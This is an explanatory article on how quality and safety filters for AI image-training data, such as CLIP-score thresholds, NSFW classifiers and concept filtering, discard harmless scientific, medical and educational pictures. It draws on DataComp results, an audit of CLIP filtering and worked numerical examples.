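# How broad hazard filters remove harmless scientific, medical and educational images from AI training data

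## How image filters work and why they discard harmless science

Training-data filtering removes text or images from a collection before an AI model learns from it. Developers of image generators, and of models that answer questions about pictures, gather billions of training images from the web and often discard most of them. They remove many because the images are tiny, duplicated or paired with unrelated text, and so would teach a model little. They remove others because the images are illegal or dangerous.

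Danger is hard to recognise in a picture because a filter has only the pixels and a few accompanying words to go on. A filter that flags laboratories, weapons or naked bodies in general also removes photographs of chemistry lessons, museum rifles and skin diseases. This loss of harmless items is called collateral removal. It matters because these pictures are part of what a model must learn from to be useful in chemistry, biology, medicine or engineering.

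Nobody appears to have published a count of the harmless science pictures that a laboratory or weapons filter removed from a web image corpus. Estimates of the loss therefore rest on arithmetic and on related evidence, such as audits of other filters, tests of safety classifiers and training experiments with other subject matter. Conclusions about laboratory pictures drawn from that evidence are inferences.

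### From web page to training corpus

Most open image corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The code for a picture on a web page often includes alt-text, a short description for people who use screen readers and for cases where the picture fails to load. The picture and its description form an image-text pair, and builders assemble a corpus from these pairs. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open corpus of 103.8 million images, includes an educational example, a labelled drawing of a plant with the web caption "31.3 A typical plant body contains three basic organs: roots, stems, and leaves".

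Few captions are that good. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the images with alt-text, 10.9% had only uninformative words such as "blank". Many site owners also write alt-text to rank higher in search results, which does little to make it accurate.

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, a benchmark for methods of choosing training data, documented the whole route from crawl to corpus with counts:

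- They collected the address and alt-text of every captioned image in the Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. After the removal of duplicates this gave about 88 billion candidates.
- They tried to download about 40 billion of these and obtained 16.8 billion pairs.
- A text classifier and an image classifier marked about 19% of the pairs as "not safe for work" (NSFW), which left 13.6 billion.
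- They took out near-copies of the images they would later use for testing, and drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the remaining 13.1 billion. They named this collection CommonPool.

The next step checks whether each caption fits its picture, which no earlier step does, and it is far stricter than anything before it. The best filter that Gadre and colleagues tried kept 1.4 billion of the 12.8 billion pairs, about one in nine. Developers have good reason to filter. A model trained on those 1.4 billion pairs classified 79.2% of the images correctly on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the unfiltered pool with the same computing budget.

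Many builders start from finished datasets instead of the crawl, so they inherit the decisions of earlier filters, and images those filters removed stay missing even if the builder's own filter is more lenient. Aubin and colleagues combined about 2.9 billion pairs from six existing collections with AI-generated images of their own. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes an image generator from the developer MOSI.AI, lists DataComp and ReLAION (a revised edition of the large LAION dataset) among its sources.

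### Quality filters and the CLIP score

A quality filter keeps the items its builder expects to improve the model. Some are simple rules about image size or caption length. The most influential quality filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures to text.

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The first turns an image x into a list of numbers, the vector g(x), and the other turns a text t into a vector h(t) of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs, so that the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions and those of a mismatched pair do not. The CLIP score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between its two vectors:

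score(x, t) = g(x) · h(t) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖h(t)‖)

A score of 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 that they are at right angles. The builder chooses a threshold and discards every pair below it. Hong and colleagues list the thresholds of the best-known corpora: 0.3 for LAION-400M, 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B, and for DataComp whatever value keeps the top 30% of the pool. The DataComp value was 0.281 with a smaller version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so a threshold means little unless the reader knows which model computed the score. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) uses a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.20.

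The score is CLIP's estimate of how well a caption matches its picture, and it does not measure the picture's educational value. A sharp electron micrograph with the alt-text "fig3b_final" would probably fail, while a posed photograph of a model in a white coat with the caption "scientist in laboratory" would probably pass. Long scientific captions are also a problem because CLIP can process at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). Aubin and colleagues found that its scores agree poorly with human judgement on detailed captions because most of the text falls outside that limit.

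Other quality filters use only the image itself. For their two largest sources, LAION and COYO, Aubin and colleagues required at least 512 pixels on each side and an "aesthetic score", an automatic estimate of how attractive the image is, of 5.0 or more. About 91 million of some 2.8 billion images, or roughly 3%, met both conditions. Gel photographs, circuit diagrams and snapshots of laboratory benches probably have below-average aesthetic scores, though this is an inference from the score's purpose.

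Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much technical text a general-purpose quality filter can discard. Reflection sorted web pages by subject before filtering them, then applied a widely used set of filtering rules to the technical pages it had kept. Those rules would have removed 80–88% of the text in each of three areas (science and engineering, program code, and mathematics), about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. The percentages do not apply to images, because the rules concern the form of written text and Reflection ran them on pages that its own filters had already approved. But image filters may discard scientific material for the same reason, which is that thresholds suited to ordinary material can wrongly reject material that looks different.

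Some developers now avoid such thresholds. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* describes starting with about 5 billion images, removing duplicates and AI-generated pictures, and training on the remaining 3 billion without further filtering. Under this approach, which the report calls "annotate rather than filter", captions mention any watermark or blurred face. A generator can then learn to leave out such blemishes when nobody asks for them. The approach offers less protection against hazardous content, because an accurate label doesn't make a dangerous image any harder to learn from. The developers also kept the safety checks already applied to their source datasets, including ReLAION.

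### What hazard filters look for

A hazard filter removes items that its builder judges unsafe. In the large open corpora, these have mostly been pornography and abuse material. Gadre and colleagues removed image-text pairs with obscene, sexually explicit or threatening text, and trained an image classifier to find explicit pictures. Aubin and colleagues first removed 1.29 million LAION images that were not in the vetted ReLAION release. They then removed another 1.19 million that at least one of three NSFW classifiers had flagged. Together the two steps removed 2.1% of the pool.

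Aubin and colleagues deliberately remove an image if any one classifier flags it. Different classifiers miss different hazardous images, so a combination misses fewer, and they accept that some harmless images will be wrongly removed. But each added classifier increases the number of harmless images removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three classifiers flags 2% of harmless dermatology photographs and that their errors are independent. Together they flag 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%.

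*Yuan-TecSwin* illustrates a method that takes fewer resources. Its developers collected a few dozen examples of unwanted images, including illegal content and meaningless content such as barcodes, then searched the corpus for the most similar images and deleted them. This should work well for barcodes. If the examples were photographs of illicit laboratories, however, the most similar images would presumably include many legitimate laboratories, because resemblance is the only criterion.

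Classifiers for moderating images on online services use longer lists of hazards, which commonly cover violence, weapons and drugs as well as sex. *SafeVision* (2025) presents one such classifier, with ten unsafe categories. Categories as broad as weapons or drugs can include harmless science images, such as engineering drawings and photos of pharmacy shelves, if nobody defines them carefully.

No developer appears to state that it filters training images for chemical or biological weapons content. OpenAI comes closest in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), where it says it filters training data for harmful content and information hazards and lists "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) among its examples. GPT‑4o was trained on text, images and audio, but OpenAI does not say whether this filter covers the images. For its image-generation data, it mentions filtering only explicit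 content, such as sexual material. It adds that most of its effective safety work comes after the first stage of training, because filtering alone cannot deal with "nuanced and context-specific harms".

Amazon addresses the hazard by testing the finished model. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), experts show the model drawings of chemical structures and check that it recognises the substance, assesses the hazard, answers the safe questions and refuses the dangerous ones. Reflection filtered its text for NSFW content and personal data and leaves detection of individual harms to future models. The closest documented filter against weapons knowledge, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), works on text about biological threats. Nobody has described using a coarse filter for laboratory images, though a developer might adopt one or may already have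 adopted one without publishing it.

### Concept filtering and its breadth

The clearest formal account of what a content filter does comes from research on child safety. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, define a concept c by a property and a labelling function L_c. The function returns True for an image x if the image shows something with that property, and False otherwise. Let D be a training set of pairs (x, t), and let C′ be the set of concepts that the developer has decided to remove. The images to be deleted are then

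D_C′ = {(x, t) in D : L_c(x) = True for at least one c in C′}

and the model trains on what is left of D. The aim is to make it very difficult for a user to generate one particular unwanted concept. To prevent that concept, in short, the developer removes every image that shows any of a chosen set of concepts.

Developers have good reason to remove more than the images that show the unwanted concept, because image generators can combine things they have only seen apart. A model that has learned what children look like and what adult sexual content looks like may put the two together, even if no training image does. Deleting the abuse images is therefore not enough, and the developer must also remove one of the two concepts. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children, because "child" is narrower and easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They also describe an earlier generator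 whose developers went much further and removed all people from the training images. Those developers could not get it to produce any image of a person, harmful or benign.

A coarse filter is a hazard filter that covers much more than the harm it is meant to prevent. One example is removing all people to prevent abuse images. Another would be removing all laboratory pictures to prevent help with chemical weapons, but the argument from combination is weaker there. An abuse image is itself the harm, and its ingredients are visual. Making a chemical weapon requires knowledge of substances and procedures, and an ordinary photograph of glassware contains very little of it. Many labelled pictures of equipment might together add up to something useful, but that possibility does not justify removing classroom photographs.

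Harmless and harmful images can be hard to tell apart by appearance. A school fume hood and an illicit laboratory both contain flasks, tubing, gloves and coloured liquids. A steel fermenter looks the same whether it holds beer yeast or a dangerous microbe. Photographs of an operation can resemble photographs of an assault, and a clinical picture of a breast with a rash looks much like a nude. The camera does not record most of what distinguishes them, such as what the liquid is or why somebody took the photograph. If the image has an accurate caption, that may supply the missing fact.

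A filter can remove harmless science for two reasons. The developer may have chosen too broad a category of images to remove, or the category may be reasonable but the detector inaccurate. These problems need different remedies, and the usual accuracy tests reveal only the second, because they compare the detector's output with the filter's own label. A detector that identified laboratory pictures perfectly would pass such a test while removing every harmless laboratory picture in the corpus. To find out whether a category is too broad, developers must check whether the removed images are harmful.

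Detectors also miss images they are meant to find. The best of more than 20 methods that Creţu and colleagues tested found 94% of the images of children, which would leave millions undetected in a corpus of billions. Developers can find more by lowering the score at which the detector flags an image, but this normally removes more harmless images too.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A corpus holds 1 billion images, including 5 million harmless laboratory pictures and 10,000 hazardous images. A hazard filter flags 95% of the hazardous images, 20% of the harmless laboratory pictures and 0.1% of everything else.

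| Kind of image | In the corpus | Share flagged | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless laboratory pictures | 5,000,000 | 20% | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Hazardous images | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 | 500 |
| Everything else | 994,990,000 | 0.1% | 994,990 | 993,995,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 0.2% | 2,004,490 | 997,995,510 |

Recall is the share of hazardous images that the filter flags, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are hazardous, here 9,500 out of 2,004,490, or 0.47%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the filter flags, which is 0.2% over the whole corpus but 20% for laboratory pictures. The pass rate is the share of a given kind of image that the filter keeps, which is 80% for harmless laboratory pictures and 99.9% for all other harmless images.

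The filter catches nearly all the hazardous images and removes only 0.2% of the corpus, but it discards a fifth of the laboratory pictures. Laboratory pictures were only 0.5% of the corpus but make up half of everything removed. A developer who looked only at the totals would be satisfied with the filter and miss this loss.

The overall removal rate is an average weighted by the size of each subject. Laboratory pictures are 0.5% of the corpus, so they can never add more than half a percentage point to the total. If the filter deleted every one of them, the overall rate would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%. Similarly, the published removal rate of 2.1% for MONET could include the complete loss of a subject that made up 2% of the pool. Nothing suggests that this happened, since the classifiers behind that figure look for sexual content, but the overall rate alone cannot rule it out.

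Low precision, however, is weak evidence that a filter is too coarse. If the filter in the example spared every harmless laboratory picture, its precision would still be only 0.95%, because hazardous images are so rare that even a tiny error rate on a billion other images produces far more false positives than there are hazardous images. The pass rate within each subject is more informative, and it also shows whether a filter makes a scarce subject scarcer. Laboratory pictures fall from 0.50% of the invented corpus to 0.40% after filtering, a pattern that Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification in their audit of CLIP filtering by demographic group.

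The hypothetical filter removes about 105 harmless laboratory pictures for each hazardous image it catches, and it misses 500 hazardous images. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the filter prevents. Someone who believed that each hazardous image could contribute to a mass-casualty attack might accept that ratio, but someone who thought the same information was easy to find online would not.

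Several published studies come close to providing real rates for such a table. *SafeVision* ran its ten-category classifier over LAION-400M, then gave each flagged image and the category's definition to four vision-language models. It kept an image only if all four agreed that it belonged in the category. The aim was to collect unsafe examples, but the rejected images are largely suspected false positives, and sorting them by subject would show which harmless subjects are wrongly flagged most often.

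*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also used similarity search to filter pictures of guns out of ImageNet. Its harmless images came from ten other classes, including koalas, otters, fire engines and desktop computers, which are easy to tell from guns. A test of whether the filter also removes harmless images would need objects more easily mistaken for guns, such as cordless drills, surveying instruments and film props.

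*No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data with varying amounts of unsafe material and found no systematic loss of quality from safety filtering. But average quality can stay level while images of a rare subject get worse, because rare subjects contribute little to the average. The paper also points out that a pool with "0%" unsafe images is free of them only according to the classifier its builder used. Recall has the same weakness, because measuring it depends on someone's labels for which images are hazardous.

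### Two filters in a row

Most pictures have to pass a quality filter and a hazard filter. The share of laboratory pictures that passes both is the share that passes the first filter multiplied by the share of those that passes the second.

Suppose that a quality filter keeps 30% of the pictures in every subject in the invented corpus. Of the 5 million laboratory pictures, 1.5 million remain. If the hazard filter then removes a fifth of these, 1.2 million are left, or 24% of the original number, compared with just under 30% for the bulk of the corpus. Now suppose that laboratory pictures have poorer captions than average and that the quality filter keeps only 20% of them. After both filters, 800,000 are left, or 16%. This is little more than half the rate for everything else, a larger relative gap than either filter produces alone.

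This calculation assumes that the two filters are independent, so that laboratory pictures which pass the quality filter are as likely as others to trigger the hazard filter. That may not hold, because clear, well-captioned scenes get the best CLIP scores and may also be the easiest for a classifier to recognise as laboratories. If the hazard filter still flags 1 million of the 5 million pictures, but these include 40% of the 1.5 million that pass the quality filter, 900,000 remain instead of 1.2 million. If the flagged pictures are mostly ones that the quality filter would have discarded anyway, and include only 10% of the 1.5 million, 1.35 million remain. With the same two pass rates, the number remaining can range from 500,000, if every flagged picture passes the quality filter, to 1.5 million, if none does.

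Real filters do overlap in this way. In one experiment, Gadre and colleagues applied two filters to 1.28 billion image-text pairs. One selected images resembling those in ImageNet and kept 293 million pairs, and the other used CLIP scores and kept 384 million. If the filters had been independent, about 88 million pairs would have passed both, but 140 million did. This is probably because both filters rely on the same CLIP model, and the first admitted only English captions, which are also the kind that CLIP learned from.

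That result concerns two quality filters, so it doesn't show which direction the effect would take when a quality filter is combined with a hazard filter. It is still a reason to check that combination, because the NSFW image classifier that Gadre and colleagues used also works from CLIP's vectors. If CLIP represents laboratory scenes in an unusual way, that could affect both the safety decision and the quality score.

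Published removal rates also depend on the order in which the filters run. With fixed thresholds, the same images survive in any order, but the share that each filter appears to remove can change greatly. Gadre and colleagues applied their safety classifiers to nearly everything they had downloaded and removed about 19%. Aubin and colleagues applied theirs after filtering for size and attractiveness, which had removed about 97% of the LAION and COYO images, and removed 2.1% of the remainder. The two teams used different classifiers on different pools, so the difference in rates can't be attributed to order alone. But the 2.1% applies to a pool of mostly large, attractive pictures, and a plain snapshot of a laboratory bench may have been removed before any safety classifier ran.

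## What quality filtering keeps and drops in DataComp

In DataComp, a competition set up by Gadre and colleagues, entrants compete to choose the best training data, whereas most machine-learning competitions give everyone the same data and compare their models. Each DataComp entrant starts from CommonPool and decides which image-text pairs to keep. The same program then trains a CLIP model on each selection and tests it on the same 38 tasks, so differences in the scores reflect the choice of data.

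DataComp comes in four sizes, with pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion image-text pairs. A training run takes four hours on one graphics processor at the smallest size and 81 hours on 512 of them at the largest. At each size, the model trains on as many pairs as the pool contains, counting repeats. If an entrant keeps only a tenth of the pool, the model trains on each kept pair about ten times. A strict filter therefore reduces variety and helps only if the pairs it keeps are worth repeating.

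In most of the tasks, the model sorts images into categories using only their names and without training on the task. In the three retrieval tasks, it matches images with captions or words.

### What the filters gained

These are some of the results at the largest size:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Retrieval | Average score, 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9 | 62.1 |
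| Top 30% by CLIP score (smaller CLIP) | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| CLIP score above 0.28 (smaller CLIP) and English caption | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score (larger CLIP) | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score (larger CLIP) and resemblance to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8 | 66.3 |

The best filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, but the average over all 38 tasks by only 4.2. One likely reason is that the filter uses ImageNet to choose the data. Gadre and colleagues sorted the pool's images into 100,000 clusters of similar pictures and kept only those that were the closest match for at least one ImageNet training image.

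The ImageNet test selects by subject as much as by quality. In the pool of 128 million pairs, about 48 million had English captions of acceptable length, and 29 million of those also passed the test. It therefore dropped roughly two in five of the pairs with acceptable captions because their images looked unlike anything in ImageNet. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include beakers, Petri dishes and oscilloscopes, so many photographs of laboratory equipment could survive. Gel images, crystal structures and phase diagrams have no obvious counterpart there, so the test may have removed whole clusters of them. This is an inference, because Gadre and colleagues did not list the discarded clusters by subject.

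The requirement for English captions also removed about two-thirds of the pairs that had passed the CLIP test. The table's second and third rows use the same CLIP model and almost the same threshold, so the language rule accounts for nearly all the difference between them. The rule improved retrieval by 2.1 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 and the average by 0.2. At the 128-million size, it lowered the average from 33.8 to 29.2. A developer who drops the rule keeps far more material, including scientific pictures from non-English websites, and loses nothing on most of these tests.

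How strict the filter should be also depends on the computing budget. With the standard budget at the 128-million size, keeping the top 30% by the smaller CLIP model gave a better average than keeping the top 40%. When Gadre and colleagues trained for ten times as long, the top 40% did better, scoring 44.2 compared with 43.0. Longer training repeats a small selection more often, and further repetition teaches the model less. Developers with large computing budgets may therefore be discarding useful pictures if they copy a threshold from a smaller experiment.

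### Whether the average hides losses in medicine

If a filter lowered a model's scores on two medical tasks by 10 points each, the average over 38 tasks would fall by about half a point, and the 4.2-point gain would more than offset that drop.

DataComp includes two medical tasks, PatchCamelyon and Camelyon17. In both, the model is given small pieces of microscope slides from lymph nodes and must decide whether they contain cancer that has spread. These tasks can't measure a loss from filtering, however, because every model that Gadre and colleagues evaluated scored close to random guessing on both, whichever filter had selected its training data.

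One explanation is that the model learned almost nothing about tissue even from the unfiltered pool. Web pages may hold too few slides, or their alt-text may not describe what the slides show. In that case the filter removed little that this kind of model could have used. Alternatively, the models may have learned useful visual features but failed to connect them with the words "metastatic tissue". Researchers can separate the two explanations with a linear probe, in which they freeze the model and train a simple classifier on its image vectors for labelled examples. Gadre and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet, where it ranked the filters almost exactly as the zero-shot test did. The same test on tissue slides would be more informative, because it does not depend on the model having linked the images to the right words.

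The other specialist tasks include satellite images, aircraft models and wild animals in camera traps. None covers chemistry, laboratory equipment, skin disease or medical scans. The main results also combine tasks into groups, so they don't show how performance on a single specialist task changes between filters.

Progress appears to have been uneven. Across all the models, ImageNet accuracy correlated almost perfectly with the 38-task average (0.99), but its correlation with individual tasks varied widely and was negative for some. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from rich and poor homes, models with higher overall accuracy had a wider gap between the average and the worst-served income group. The wider gap shows only that recognition of poorer households' objects improved less, not that it got worse.

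The tasks also favour photographs. In a separate part of DataComp, Gadre and colleagues trained models on outside collections, including parts of the stock library Shutterstock. With the 128-million budget, a model trained on its photographs reached 34.2% on ImageNet, while one trained on its illustrations reached 5.3%. An entrant who chose sources by ImageNet score would drop the illustrations. Yet with ten times the budget, the full library of photographs and drawings gave an average score of 45.6, compared with 39.8 for the photographs alone. Some of that gain may come from size, since the full library is nearly twice as large. The result still suggests that drawings can be valuable in a mixture even when they make a poor training set by themselves. This matters for science because so much of it is taught with drawings.

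### The audit by Hong and colleagues

DataComp's scores measure how a filter affects the finished model. Hong and colleagues instead examined which kinds of image-text pairs the CLIP filter keeps. They took the smallest version of CommonPool, with 12.8 million pairs, and kept the 3.84 million (30%) with the highest scores from the larger CLIP model. They then grouped the pairs in several ways and compared the groups' pass rates. CommonPool has no information about the people in its pictures, so they inferred it from captions, faces and web addresses.

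Hong and colleagues searched captions for identity words from a list in an earlier audit of a text corpus. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. For comparison, 61% of captions with "woman" or "women" passed. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they were about men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they were about women.

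Amazon's face-recognition service checked 100,000 images and found about 11,000 with exactly one face. Faces it labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. Among children and teenagers, girls passed the filter more often than boys, while among older people, men passed more often than women. A second method, which compared each face with a reference set of 597 people, gave pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women.

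English was the most common language in a random sample of 100,000 pairs, making up 35.5%, and it had the highest pass rate, 48%. The languages with the next highest pass rates were all Western European, including Spanish, Dutch and French. Pairs from websites with Western country domains also passed more often than others. This gap narrowed when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, so language explains part of it.

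Most of the 20 websites with the highest pass rates were stock-photo libraries or online shops. Hong and colleagues also classified a random 100,000 websites by subject, using a service from the internet company Cloudflare. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category, photography. Education was among the five most common categories in the pool, but Hong and colleagues do not discuss how often images from education or science sites passed.

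Hong and colleagues point out that a group's pictures may pass more often because they come from websites that write better alt-text, so the audit does not show that CLIP rejects a picture because of who or what is in it. Well-known American and British newspapers had high pass rates, although the news category as a whole was below average, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. The audit also begins after DataComp's NSFW filter, so it does not cover anything that filter removed.

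### Exclusion amplification

Several of these results are cases of exclusion amplification, in which filtering makes scarce material scarcer still. The change in a group's share is easy to calculate:

share after filtering = share before filtering × (group's pass rate / overall pass rate)

About 48% of English pairs passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs, so English rose from 35.5% of the pairs before filtering to about 57% after. The combined share of all other languages fell from 64.5% to 43%, which implies that only about one in five of their pairs passed. Among languages with at least 100 pairs in the sample, the more common ones had significantly higher pass rates.

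CLIP's own training may explain this. Hong and colleagues suggest that CLIP, used as a filter, may favour material similar to its training data. OpenAI never released that data, but *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how the company searched the web for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries, keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries were common words, word pairs and names from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet, according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025).

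That recipe both helps and hurts the coverage of science. A list of half a million terms must have included many scientific ones, and the limit of 20,000 pairs per term kept popular subjects from crowding out the rest. But the limit could not add pictures of rare subjects. A technique with 200 captioned pictures on the web would have contributed at most 200 pairs, and CLIP's scores for such pictures are probably less reliable than its scores for pictures of dogs or cars.

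Rare subjects don't always do badly, though. White faces made up 66.8% of the faces that Hong and colleagues classified by race, yet they passed less often than Black or Latino faces. Stock-photo sites had fewer pairs in the pool than the most popular categories but had the highest pass rate. Educational material can also pass a CLIP filter very easily. Teachers Pay Teachers, a site where teachers sell classroom materials to each other and many of the images are worksheets, was among the 20 sites with the highest pass rates.

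Stock libraries, shops and Teachers Pay Teachers all sell things that customers find by searching, so they have a financial reason to describe each picture in plain words. If that explains their pass rates, a picture's chance of passing the filter depends heavily on who published it. A laboratory supplier's photograph of a centrifuge should then do better than a snapshot of the same centrifuge in a university's gallery. Filtering would therefore change which pictures of science remain, as well as how many. The audit did not test scientific subjects, so this remains a hypothesis.

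Gadre and colleagues tried rebalancing the data at the 128-million size so that scarce subjects would appear as often as common ones. They used an object detector to sort images into 1,203 categories and drew equal numbers from each, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.6% to 3.8%. They suspect repetition was the cause. CLIP learns by comparing each caption with the other images in the same batch and treating those as wrong answers. When a rare image appears many times, the model sometimes has to treat a copy of the right answer as a wrong one. Collecting more pictures of a rare subject avoids this problem, and so does keeping those already in the pool.

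### A hazard rule based on websites

In an analysis closer to a hazard filter, Hong and colleagues also grouped several of Cloudflare's website labels, including pornography, violence, extremism and weapons, as NSFW. Of about 400,000 pairs whose websites Cloudflare could classify, 4,104 came from sites in this group. They read the captions of these pairs and found sexually explicit text in 211.

They recommend deleting everything from such sites as a simple, practical but incomplete way to reduce harmful content. On their figures, the rule would delete about 18 image-caption pairs without an explicit caption for every pair with one. That ratio overstates the harmless share, perhaps greatly, because they read only English text and chose not to look at the images. A pornographic picture can have an innocent caption.

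The weapons label could also cover sites about antique firearms, archery or military history. The rule would then remove all of those sites' pictures, including close-ups of mechanisms and maps of battlefields. It would be a coarse filter in the sense used here, since it selects by publisher without examining the pictures. Hong and colleagues do not say how many of the 4,104 pairs came from weapons sites, so the size of this effect is unknown.

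### T-MARS and pictures with writing in them

Worksheets have a high pass rate, possibly because CLIP can read to some extent. An image with the words "Fractions Worksheet" printed across the top matches the caption "fractions worksheet" whatever else it shows. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) treat this as a defect. They examined 500 LAION pairs by hand and found that about 40% of the images contained writing that matched the caption. In about half of those, such as many book covers, only the writing matched. They worry that a model trained on such images learns to read instead of learning what things look like.

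Their method, whose name stands for Text Masking and Re-Scoring, has four steps:

1. A detector finds the areas of the image that contain writing. It does not read the words, which makes it about ten times cheaper than methods that do.
2. The program paints over each area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. CLIP scores the masked image against the original caption.
4. The program discards the pairs with the lowest scores. In the experiments on LAION this was the bottom half, and on DataComp it was every pair below 0.281. The model then trains on the surviving images with their writing intact.

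At DataComp's 128-million size, T-MARS reached 33.0% on ImageNet, compared with 27.3% for the ordinary CLIP filter and 17.6% for no filter. Adding a second filter, which looks for mismatched pairs, raised this to 33.8%. The average over the 38 tasks rose from 32.8 with the CLIP filter to 36.1 with T-MARS alone.

When Maini and colleagues applied the method to their 500 hand-sorted pairs, it kept these shares of the three main kinds:

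| What matches the caption | Pairs in sample | Pairs kept | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene or object only | 234 | 158 | 68% |
| Both the scene or object and the writing | 96 | 46 | 48% |
| The writing only | 103 | 8 | 8% |

Most labelled diagrams belong in the second row, where the filter dropped slightly more than half. Its predecessor, which removes any image whose writing overlaps with the caption, kept only 21 of the 96. Another experiment by Maini and colleagues suggests that losing these images can reduce a model's accuracy. They added different kinds of image to a small training set and measured the effect. Images in which only the writing matched the caption lowered accuracy as much as mislabelled ones, but images in which both the writing and the visual content matched helped at least as much as images with no writing.

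Some diagrams would probably survive better than others. A drawing of a flower still looks like a flower after the program has painted over "petal" and "stamen". A graph of reaction rate against temperature becomes a curve on unlabelled axes. A structural formula loses the letters for its oxygen and nitrogen atoms, and CLIP would have to recognise the compound from the remaining lines. A periodic table would lose almost everything. These predictions follow from how the method works, and Maini and colleagues did not separate diagrams from wine labels or film posters in their sample.

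Worksheets do very well under an ordinary CLIP filter but would probably do badly under T-MARS. Which filter is better depends on what the model is for. Maini and colleagues built T-MARS for models that recognise objects, and only three of DataComp's 38 tasks depend on reading letters or digits. A model that must answer questions about figures in a chemistry paper has to connect the labels with the drawing, so labelled diagrams are among the best images to train it on.

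### Later filters

Work since 2025 has not displaced the CLIP score. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tests an alternative at DataComp's smallest size, ranking pairs by how informative the caption or the image is. A specific caption scores higher than one that could describe almost anything, which in theory should suit specialist material. Selecting by caption kept a quarter of the pool and gave about the same average score as no filtering, with better results on ImageNet. Selecting by image did worse than no filtering. Neither method beat the CLIP score, which the paper calls "a very strong baseline".

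Other developers replace CLIP with a small model that scores each image-caption pair out of ten. *Trust the Model* (2025) describes one such filter. Such models can often handle longer captions than CLIP, which could help with detailed scientific ones. But the paper supports its scores by showing that, on 4,994 pairs, higher scores go with higher CLIP scores. That is reasonable evidence that the new filter works on ordinary pictures, but not that it corrects CLIP's mistakes, because a filter that made the same mistakes would also pass this check.

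The older filters also remain influential through LAION, which is still the most common source of training data for open versions of CLIP, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. Hong and colleagues expect that their findings may extend to LAION because its builders filtered it in much the same way.

Measuring the effect on science images would not take much work. Gadre and colleagues published the alt-text, web address and CLIP score of every pair in CommonPool, and Hong and colleagues published their code. Without downloading any images, a researcher could search the captions for words such as "centrifuge", "micrograph" and "titration", and calculate the share of matches for each word that passes the threshold. The same search could compare university websites with suppliers and stock libraries. It would miss science images whose captions do not name their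 subject. Those are the most likely to fail, so the true pass rate would be lower than the measured one.

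## How safety classifiers treat harmless pictures

A classifier's false positive rate depends heavily on the pictures used to measure it. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three classifiers of sexual content on photographs assumed to be harmless, so every flag counted as a mistake. One set has 11,628 pictures of people from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Another has 11,106 pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which Google gathered automatically from the web. A control set has 11,685 pictures without people.

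The classifiers work in different ways:

- NSFW-CNN sorts images into five types, including "neutral", "drawings" and "porn", and flags an image if its "porn" score is above 0.7.
- CLIP-classifier passes CLIP's vector for the image to a small network trained on about 242,000 LAION images. The organisation behind LAION offers it to people who want to filter the dataset themselves.
- CLIP-distance compares the image's vector with CLIP's vectors for 17 undisclosed sexual concepts and flags close matches. It comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a safety check.

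These are the shares of harmless pictures that each one flagged:

| Classifier | No people | MSCOCO | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 0.09% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| CLIP-classifier | 0.009% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| CLIP-distance | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

The rates are calculated from the published counts. Leu and colleagues report a rate of 0.397% for NSFW-CNN on the control set, but 10 flags in 11,685 pictures is 0.09%.

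CLIP-classifier made one mistake on the control set of pictures without people and 834 on GCC. A developer who had tested only on the control set would have picked it as the most accurate of the three classifiers, but it was the least accurate on GCC. The share of a whole corpus that it flagged would depend on how many pictures resembled GCC. It would flag about 0.8% if a tenth did and the rest resembled the control set, and 3% if four-tenths did.

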